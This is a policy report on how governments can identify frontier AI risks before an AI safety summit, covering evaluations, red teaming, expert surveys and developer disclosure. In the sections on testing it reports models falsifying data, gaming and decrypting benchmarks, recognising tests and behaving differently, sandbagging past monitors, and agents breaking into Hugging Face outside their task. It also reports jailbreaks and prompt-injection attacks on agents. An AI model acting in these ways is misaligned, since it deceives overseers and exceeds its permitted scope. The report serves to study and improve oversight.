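# Policy levers for identifying risks from frontier AI models before a safety summit

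## What governments need to find out, and why a summit sets a deadline

A policy lever is an action a government can take to change what companies or others do, such as a request, a law, a grant or a contract term. Since 2023 several governments have used such levers to learn what harm the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models could do, because the few companies that build these models hold most of the evidence. The problem became urgent for the UK government in the summer of 2023, as it prepared to host the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November. Switzerland will host the fifth summit in the series in Geneva in June 2027.

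### Models, risks and tests

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT. A frontier model is a foundation model about as capable as the best in existence, or more so. A developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, defined frontier models similarly, as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That definition excluded powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It also meant that the set of frontier models would change as better ones appeared. The best models of 2023 stopped qualifying long ago, so a government that lists models by name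 in a rule has to keep updating the list.

Risk identification means finding out which harms a model could cause and how. It comes before assessing how large a risk is and before reducing it. To identify the risk that a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, a tester has to show that it can find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and write a program that exploits it, and that a person of modest skill could get it to do so. To assess the risk, someone has to estimate how many people would try, how much the model adds to what they could already do with a search engine, and how long the hospital would be out of action. Reducing the risk could mean training the model to refuse, restricting who may use it, or fixing the software before an attack.

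Identifying a route to harm and estimating the size of the risk require different evidence. One successful test can establish that a route exists. The size of the risk depends on attackers and victims, and a developer knows little more about them than anyone else does. A government short of time can therefore hope to bring a list of demonstrated routes to harm to a summit, but should expect much less agreement about how large the risks are.

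A test that fails to find a capability does not prove that the model lacks it. According to the UK government's paper, researchers and users frequently found capabilities that tests before release had missed. The paper gave several reasons. A better-worded prompt can raise a model's performance. For example, asking it to work "step by step" improves its answers to maths problems. Users can also connect the model to a web browser or other tools, or wrap it in a program, known as a scaffold, that has it plan a task and carry out the plan one step at a time. Further training on a small, well-chosen set of data can improve its performance in one field. These methods cost a tiny fraction of what the original training did, so many people can use them once they have access to the model. The hospital test might therefore fail in March and succeed in June on the same model. The paper also accepted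 that nobody could reliably predict which specific new abilities a larger model would gain.

People disagree about which harms governments should look for. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, sorted the Bletchley discussions into misuse (especially for cyberattacks and biological weapons), unexpected capabilities, loss of control over AI systems, and the effects of AI as it spreads through society, such as discrimination and lost jobs. Many civil society groups thought the summit paid far too little attention to these societal effects, and some saw the focus on frontier models as corporate capture of AI safety. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked in a speech that week whether a faulty algorithm that removes a pensioner from a health plan is not "existential" for the pensioner. This dispute affects the choice of policy lever because different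 harms require evidence from different sources. Developers hold most of the evidence about what a new model can do, but governments would have to go to the insurer and the pensioner to learn about a case like the one Harris described, since access to OpenAI's laboratories would not reveal it.

### The information gap

In August 2023, two British research groups, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), published a briefing paper for UK policymakers. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) said that most information about technical progress, and about where risks arise from it, "remains contained within industry", and that developers often had little incentive to share it.

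Nobody else can run a developer's model before release without permission, and after release outsiders usually reach it only through the developer's service, with its filters in place. Developers also hold the results of their internal tests, including the tests that went badly, and the logs of customer misuse and model failures.

Developers have commercial reasons to share this information selectively. Reassuring results help sell the product, while alarming ones can delay a launch or be used later in a lawsuit, and a detailed account of either may show a rival how the model works. Some secrecy is defensible, since a full report on how a model helped with a cyberattack is also a set of instructions. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company left something out for safety or for convenience. Competition further discourages disclosure, because a company that reveals its problems when its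 rivals do not is the only one embarrassed. Janjeva and colleagues listed such "race-to-the-bottom dynamics" among the barriers to better policy.

Governments could not easily make up the difference. The UK government's paper put the cost of developing the most capable models of 2023 in the tens of millions of pounds and expected it to reach hundreds of millions or billions. Janjeva and colleagues wrote that the UK struggled to finance projects on that scale and to attract experts from the private sector. In their view, this weakness is arguably why governments find it easier to welcome voluntary commitments, like those several US companies made in July 2023, than to impose rules.

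The paper proposed that developers report each model's purpose, training compute, standard benchmark scores and training data to government. A central register could hold this information. That would have been a real advance in 2023, but an official could have all this information and still not know whether the model can help someone break into a hospital's network. Finding that out takes a capability evaluation, which is a structured test of whether a model can do something dangerous. The paper's proposal relied on independent auditors for these evaluations.

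### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

The summits began with a focus on this kind of evidence. In November 2023 the US, China and others signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI, among other risks, according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. In Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about testing and security. The Paris summit of February 2025 replaced "safety" with "action" in its title, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote investment and a French path between the US and China. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 had "impact" as its theme and drew some 300,000 visitors. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. Geneva will host the next summit on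 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

The texts changed along with the titles. In Seoul, developers promised to assess risks across a model's life, to define thresholds of intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In New Delhi, they promised to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out that the governments' declaration there left out frontier AI, and CEPA's *AI Summitry Growth Beats Safety* reports that the words "risk" and "safety" do not occur in it. Brookings is more generous, noting that the declaration calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational" and that work on testing and standards continued on the sidelines. Still, a government will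 learn little about dangerous capabilities from statistics on everyday use.

Broader and softer texts attracted more signatures. The US refused to sign in Paris, but in New Delhi it joined 91 countries and international organisations in endorsing the declaration. At the same summit, the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Any policy lever that depends on a binding agreement between states has to overcome that opposition.

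The Swiss government has so far decided more about the Geneva summit's general direction than its content. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a press release of 12 August, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and sets two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate to lead the work. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors will have no influence on the agenda. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes a series of preparatory events, called "Road to Geneva", that is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It also says the framework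 should stay open enough to take in new developments.

Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, said in July 2026 that Switzerland wanted to stress the participation of developing countries and a form of governance that works in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Two days later he called international governance of AI a good thing if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). An earlier consultation, ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), found support for infrastructure that outsiders can audit and for tools that stay useful after the summit. These priorities leave room for evidence about frontier models, but the Council's August announcement does not mention such models, so somebody would have to put them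 on the agenda.

### What a fixed date changes

A summit gives ministers a date they cannot easily move, and they can set developers the same deadline. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the Seoul signatories agreed to publish their plans for handling severe risks before the Paris summit. IAPS's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, which introduces a memo led by researchers at Oxford, credits the early summits' results partly to their regular schedule and their ability to extract concrete commitments. But a year after Paris, IAPS found that several signatories had still not published the promised plans.

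Publicity puts some of the pressure on developers that law would otherwise apply. The heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all attended the New Delhi summit, along with more than twenty heads of state and government. In front of that audience, a chief executive would rather announce something than explain a refusal. Several developers published safety policies for the Bletchley summit when the UK government asked. But the same pressure encourages developers to publish what will sound good at the summit, which may not be the information risk analysts most need.

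The evidence a government needs also depends on who attends the summit. Bletchley brought in nine countries from outside the usual groups of rich democracies, including China, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. A finding that rests on one company's word, or on secret British intelligence, is unlikely to persuade them. The UK government seems to have recognised this. It had outside experts, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, comment on its discussion paper, and it stated that the paper was not government policy.

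Most legislation takes too long to pass between summits, which are six and a half to sixteen months apart. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and Janjeva and colleagues still listed it as a draft in August 2023. Executive action can be quicker. Days before the Bletchley summit, the Biden administration issued an order requiring developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A compulsory lever will usually help at a summit only if legislators passed the law for it years earlier.

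A government also cannot count on the next host to follow up. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an update to the Oxford memo, notes that the series still runs on informal rules, an improvised secretariat and agendas set by each host. It argues for a more durable secretariat and separate technical meetings, so that wider participation does not crowd out sustained work on frontier AI.

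### The UK in mid-2023 and the three aims

The UK government had two conflicting approaches to AI when it took on the first summit. Its white paper on AI, published earlier in 2023, favoured broad principles over new rules, chiefly to avoid deterring investment. Meanwhile the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his senior colleagues raised AI safety whenever they discussed foreign policy. Janjeva and colleagues attributed the mismatch to confusion about what the risks were. The government had set up a publicly funded taskforce to study frontier models, and RAND Europe, a research institute, held a workshop in September on ways to identify their risks. But the summit was only months away, and most of the leading developers were headquartered in the US.

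The CETaS and CLTR paper grouped the government's options under three aims. The first, visibility, covered reports from developers, independent audits, engagement with industry bodies, systematic collection of incidents, and bounties for outsiders who find flaws and disclose them responsibly. The second, best practice, included impact assessments before release, monitoring afterwards and watermarks on AI-generated content. The third, incentives and enforcement, covered investment in the UK's AI assurance industry, a ban on autonomous AI agents in certain parts of critical infrastructure, and an examination of licensing, registration and liability.

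Only some of these measures identify risks. Others, such as watermarks or a ban on AI agents in power stations, reduce risks that somebody has already found. The paper argued that the aims support one another, since a government that can see what developers are doing can recommend good practice with more authority and later enforce it. This is persuasive, but seeing what developers are doing also depends on enforcement. Without it, a government sees what developers choose to show it, and in autumn 2023 the UK had very few means of enforcement.

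### Four questions for any lever

A government choosing among levers with a summit ahead of it needs to ask four things about each.

1. What information does it yield? A developer's description of its own tests is worth less than the results, and the results are worth less than a chance to run the tests again.
2. Whose consent does it need? It may be the developer's, a parliament's or another state's. Whoever has to agree can also refuse, or agree to something smaller.
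3. What is its lead time, meaning the time between the decision to use it and the first usable finding about risk? A letter to a company may bring an answer in weeks. A new testing body has to hire people first.
4. What does it cost, and what does it distort? Money and scarce experts are the obvious costs. The distortions are harder to see in advance: a developer that must report every dangerous result has a reason to run fewer tests, and a tester who needs the developer's goodwill for next year's access has a reason to write a gentle report.

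## Methods for finding risks and what each can miss

A government that has access to a model, or money to study one, still has to choose a method for finding risks. If the method is weak, a stronger law or a larger grant only produces more weak evidence. The four main methods are capability evaluation and red teaming, which test the model itself, and expert elicitation and table-top exercises, which rely on people's judgement.

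### Capability evaluation

A capability evaluation requires a model, a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Cyber evaluations often use "capture the flag" tasks, in which testers hide a piece of text, the flag, inside a vulnerable computer system and the model has to break in to retrieve it. The testers give the model suitable tools, run it many times and calculate its success rate on each task. If a threshold was set in advance, they can also judge whether the model has crossed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, says that Astra crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

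Other teams can repeat the same tasks on other models, which makes the results easier to compare than those of the other methods. But a score can be too low if the testers did not draw out everything the model can do, or too high if the model found a way round the task. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government's testing body, reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs of BrowseComp, a test of how well a model finds obscure information on the web, in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Its score in those runs does not measure its search skills, although the decryption revealed an ability that the test was not designed to measure.

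### Red teaming

In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a model misbehave. The US military used the term in the 1960s for teams that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and computer security later borrowed it. The organisers choose a model, a threat model (a statement of which harms and attackers to consider), a team and a time limit. The team tries one prompt after another, adjusting to the model's answers, and records the attacks that worked.

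Capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while red teaming usually tests whether someone can get past its safeguards. Many people use the terms interchangeably, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, found at a workshop on AI testing.

A single red-teaming result can show that a model's safeguards fail, but it may not apply to the version that is released. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a technique that defeats the model's safeguards across many kinds of request. That result applies to a version the public never used. OpenAI said it fixed the problem before launch, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

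RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held an online workshop on red teaming on 12 September 2023, 50 days before the Bletchley summit opened, to inform the UK government's thinking. The participants came from universities and public research bodies, charities and other NGOs, companies, the legal profession and government. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises their views. The participants thought people used the term "red teaming" loosely and first needed a shared vocabulary and shared norms, including norms on whom to involve and how to share findings. They also wanted red teams to include people with varied perspectives who understood the risk, the field and the likely adversaries.

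They found red teaming useful for medium-term risks and for assessing known ones, but poor at identifying unknown or chronic risks. A red team needs a target, so it can't be assigned a risk nobody has identified. Chronic risks build up slowly. If doctors gradually lose the ability to read scans because software does it for them, no single conversation with the software will reveal the problem, however hostile the tester.

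The participants also held that red teaming is "not a governance mechanism in itself". A red team can report that a model helps with cyberattacks, but someone else has to decide whether to delay its release. For the same reason, they advised against legal mandates centred on one method such as red teaming, and said any mandate should cover a developer's whole framework for managing risk. This advice is sound, because a company could satisfy a bare duty to red team with a weak team and an easy target. But an official can check fairly easily whether a red team did its work, whereas judging a whole framework takes expertise that few governments had in 2023.

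RAND published the summary on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. The process took only seven weeks, but it gave the government advice about a method and no new findings about any model.

### How many attempts are enough

Models give varying answers to the same prompt, so a flaw may appear only occasionally. Suppose it appears in any one attempt with probability p. The chance that n independent attempts all miss it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. For a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, that figure has to fall to 0.05, which gives

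n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the flaw appears once in 1,000 attempts, p is 0.001, and n comes to about 2,995. For rare flaws, dividing three by p gives nearly the same answer. The rule also works in reverse: a tester who sees no failure in 3,000 attempts can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. If users then make a million similar requests a day, a flaw at that rate would appear about 1,000 times daily.

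Recent models do fail at rates this low. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, gave OpenAI's models a simulated research task that gave them a motive to falsify data. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, according to OpenAI's system card. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. In another test, OpenAI re-created 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks and had Astra take the next step in each. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them. At that rate, a tester would need roughly 4,800 such tasks for a 95% chance of catching at least one case.

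The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often are not. Three thousand rewordings of one prompt tend to fail together, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent attempts. A determined attacker also learns from each refusal, so their chance of success may rise with every try.

A bigger problem is that no number of attempts will find a kind of flaw that nobody looks for. If none of the testers' prompts can trigger the flaw, p is zero within the test, and the formula gives no answer. The flaw may also appear without anyone noticing. A tester who checks only the model's final answer for dangerous instructions will miss what the model did before answering.

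In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The company built a test of whether a model attacks infrastructure outside its assigned task only after this incident, and it is still developing tests of how separate agents find and contact one another. When it examined GPT-5.6 Sol on similar problems, the model speculated about the presence of other agents, and about contacting them, in 43% of the sampled runs. At that rate, six runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, if someone reads the runs to look for it.

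### The charge of "security theater"

In the months around the Bletchley summit, red teaming became a common response to worries about AI. The Biden administration's order mentioned it eight times. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises to see what the term covered in practice, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2 and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers found no agreement on scope, method or what counted as success. Crowds of testers with limited time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce and left harder ones untested. The organisers of only three exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found, although one of the three released all 38,961 attacks.

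Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk verged on "security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them. They accepted that companies might use it effectively in private. They drew up a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. These include which version of the model the team will test, whether the team's resources match those of a real adversary, who will see the report, and who has to fix the problems found.

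Others have since tried to make red teaming more rigorous. CSET suggested testing a model with and without its safeguards to see what the safeguards add, and measuring how much a prompt has to change before it works on a newer version. It also suggested testing whole systems, since a model connected to a search engine can fail in ways that the model alone does not. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise proposes red teaming at two levels, the model and the wider system across its development. Repeating tests also matters because the results can change. The World Economic Forum (2025) cites Duke University research in which the same set of attacks succeeded more often in February 2025 than in January, and results varied with the user's location.

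Developers now do some of this. In the Astra system card, OpenAI gives results by the number of attempts an attacker gets, and counts the model as safe only if it withstands all of them. Half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests came from an automated attacker that had played no part in the model's training. The outside firm Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks in which hidden instructions in web pages or files try to take control of an agent. With 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Figures like these are much more useful than a vague assurance that red teaming took place, but the developer still chooses which threats to cover and which results to publish.

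### Red teaming by the public

Company testers may also share the company's blind spots. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises from late 2024 in which the non-profit Humane Intelligence, working with public bodies, brought in outsiders.

The first exercise was open to any adult living in the US and enrolled 457 people. In September and October, they worked online to try to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser invent facts, and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise at a security conference that October, where two teams attacked office software that four owners had volunteered. The exercise also tested whether a US government list of AI risks was a useful guide for red teams. The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority,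 looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that other governments could copy this model, but they do not report how many flaws each exercise found, so its value is hard to judge. The Singapore exercise has the clearest rationale, because a team in California is unlikely to notice an insult in a language it does not speak. The organisers also say that its data helped to build new tests. Film spoilers are much less serious than the dangers that worried ministers at Bletchley, and a member of the public can seldom judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society, treats public exercises partly as a way to raise awareness of how these systems fail and to bring in communities' concerns. Public exercises may well be better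 at that than at finding severe risks.

These methods can also produce results too late for a summit. On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the Royal Society and Humane Intelligence had 40 postgraduate students in health and climate science test language models for scientific disinformation. The Royal Society's note on the event, *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* (2024), appeared on 23 May 2024, the day after the next summit ended in Seoul.

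### Models that recognise tests

Any test of a model's behaviour assumes that the model will behave the same way in ordinary use, an assumption that has become harder to defend. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and testers can search it for remarks about being tested. In October 2025, Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* reported such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic called this an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

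In Apollo's tests of Astra in 2026, the figure was 41.1% at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 had reached 27.7% at the very high setting. Apollo had three days for its tests and could read the chain of thought on two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) named Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models in which the lab Neo Research had found test awareness.

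A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. For its Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

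Whether models behave more or less safely in evaluations than in real use seems to vary. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six of their models behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did change the results, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction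 from a true one. A government therefore cannot correct for these gaps by discounting every reassuring result by a fixed amount.

Capability evaluations can also miss risks if a model deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, the model could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI did not report Astra doing this unprompted, but the result makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability.

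Models are less likely to recognize a test when it is more realistic. In the simulation built from employees' past tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, far below the rates in Apollo's scenarios. OpenAI also had another model guess which of two records was real. That model picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But testers need records of real use to build such a simulation, and these belong to the developer.

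### Expert elicitation

A government can ask experts about harms that no test of a model can reveal. In structured expert elicitation, panel members rate a list of risks on a scale and explain their estimates. In the Delphi method, the experts answer separately and anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to the most eminent panel member.

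For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, which 214 experts completed. The panel considered 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would continue as they were, and once assuming cost-effective measures against AI risks.

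The panel estimated that, under current practice, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. The results for four of the risks it rated most severe are below.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, current practice | With cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
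| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm also stayed above 10% with the measures in place, as did inequality and unemployment. Participants in the 2023 workshop thought red teaming would miss these slow-building harms. The study also did not need any developer's permission.

The survey's categories overlap, since an AI system that helps make a bioweapon could count under either of the first two rows. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the numbers into one overall figure. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panellists are specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that 79% came from Europe or North America. Forecasting tournaments have produced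 estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for AI catastrophes by 2030, though they defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths. The experts also disagreed about priorities. When asked to name their three greatest concerns, only 26.8% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks.

A panel like this ranks risks that people have already described. The 24 categories came from 74 existing frameworks, so the form left out any danger missing from all of them. The results came out in June 2026, nine months after the first round, and several generations of models had appeared in the meantime. A government with less time could run a smaller panel with fewer questions, though its results would be less broad.

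### Table-top exercises

A table-top exercise tests the government instead of the model. The organisers write a crisis scenario, assign roles to officials and have them decide what to do as events unfold. They then record which decisions participants found hard and what information or powers they lacked. RAND has run a series in which participants play the senior committee of the US National Security Council. In one set of ten exercises, described by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) in *Infinite Potential*, 119 officials, analysts and specialists responded to a simulated pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

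Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila. Each put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet ministers. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the officials had to consider acting against its developer, a national champion that their own government had funded. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards, whose trained parameters anyone could download, so any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use.

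Participants had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. They also did not know how exposed their countries' critical infrastructure was. A ministry can work on both problems before a real attack, and a capability evaluation would probably not have revealed them.

The exercises are not evidence that a model like FlowGPT could do what it did in the script, because the scriptwriters decided its actions in advance. An exercise built on an implausible attack will prepare officials for the wrong crisis, so the scenario has to draw on technical evidence from elsewhere. The organisers of these exercises used the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

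Table-top exercises suit a summit's timetable unusually well because the participants are the audience and can learn from them without a published report. *AI & Cyber* (2025), a briefing on the French government's cybersecurity website, describes a crisis exercise prepared for the Paris summit. In the three RAND exercises, though, the officials repeatedly found that they had no independent way to evaluate the model and knew only what its developer chose to share.

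## Getting developers to disclose what they know

A government can learn more about a model by asking the developer or by passing a law that requires the developer to answer. Asking is faster, and the UK tried it first.

### The UK's request before Bletchley

In September 2023, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, five days before the summit opened. A seventh company, Inflection, also replied. This took less than two months and needed no new law.

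On the same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide for people reading the policies. It set out nine kinds of safety practice. Many leading companies had promised in July to follow six of them, numbers 2 to 7 below.

1. Responsible capability scaling, which means setting risk thresholds in advance and preparing to pause if the agreed safeguards are not ready
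2. Model evaluations and red teaming
3. Reporting on models and sharing information with governments, other developers and the public
4. Security controls, especially for model weights, the trained parameters that anyone who steals them can use to run the model
5. A way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
6. Identifiers of AI-generated material, such as watermarks
7. Research on the risks that AI poses
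8. Preventing misuse and monitoring for it
9. Controls on training data, and audits of it

The guide was quite demanding on capability scaling. A developer would define each threshold by observations so specific that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. The developer would inform the government when a model crossed a threshold, and again before release, after putting safeguards in place and reassessing the remaining risk. A ministry that received both notices would learn of a dangerous capability before the public could use it. But the government said it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and left each company to decide what applied to it.

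Critics thought the request left out the most important thing, an independent assessment of the risk each company was creating. The guide listed outside evaluators and independent audits as options, but no company had to choose them. The request also didn't address what governments would do if tests showed that nobody could safely continue. The answers were hard to compare. One company offered up to $15,000 to outsiders who reported flaws and another up to $20,000, but readers can learn almost nothing from those amounts about whose models are safer. Reviewers who ranked the policies all put Meta last but disagreed about the middle of the ranking.

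The larger limitation was that Donelan asked companies for their policies, so they described what they intended to do. A company could answer in full without revealing any test results.

### The Seoul commitments and how developers kept them

This one-off request became a standing promise in May 2024, when sixteen developers agreed in the Seoul commitments to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. A safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. More developers joined after Seoul.

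Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve developers that had kept the promise. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Mistral, the best-known French developer, missed the deadline set for the Paris summit in its own country. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, never signed.

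The researchers, from the French non-profit SaferAI, then scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings. On each criterion, a framework scored from 0%, if it did not mention the practice, to 100%, if it met the highest standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earned a lower score than a commitment such as "we will". One or two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked all 780 for consistency.

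Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The table shows the scores under each heading. The last column gives the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion.

| Heading | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
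| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company tells outsiders. It has the widest gap between the median and the combined score, at 55 percentage points. The median score for having a dedicated risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, although neither measure requires a scientific breakthrough.

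The results for risk identification matter most to a government preparing for a summit. Most of the twelve frameworks covered two to four familiar dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and few gave reasons for leaving others out. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios of how a model could lead to harm. None of the frameworks gave a probability or severity for the risks it identified, and none included a commitment to a process for finding new kinds of risk. A government that read all twelve would learn little beyond which dangers the industry already watches for.

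The benchmark behind these scores is deliberately aspirational, since aviation had decades to develop its methods. The researchers scored documents, so a company with careful staff but a thin policy would do badly. They checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The low overall level of the scores seems more reliable than the order, because rankings depend on the method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

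Developers can also change or break their published commitments. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. The company released it without a model card (a summary of its properties and test results), although it had committed to share evaluation results. Outsiders could notice this only because xAI had published something to compare its conduct with, which is probably the best argument for asking developers to publish frameworks.

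### Asking for facts instead of policies

The UK could have asked developers for more information in 2023. That summer the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, published Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, which suggested that developers regularly report to government on individual models. These "training run reports" would cover only models that used especially large amounts of computation or had especially general capabilities.

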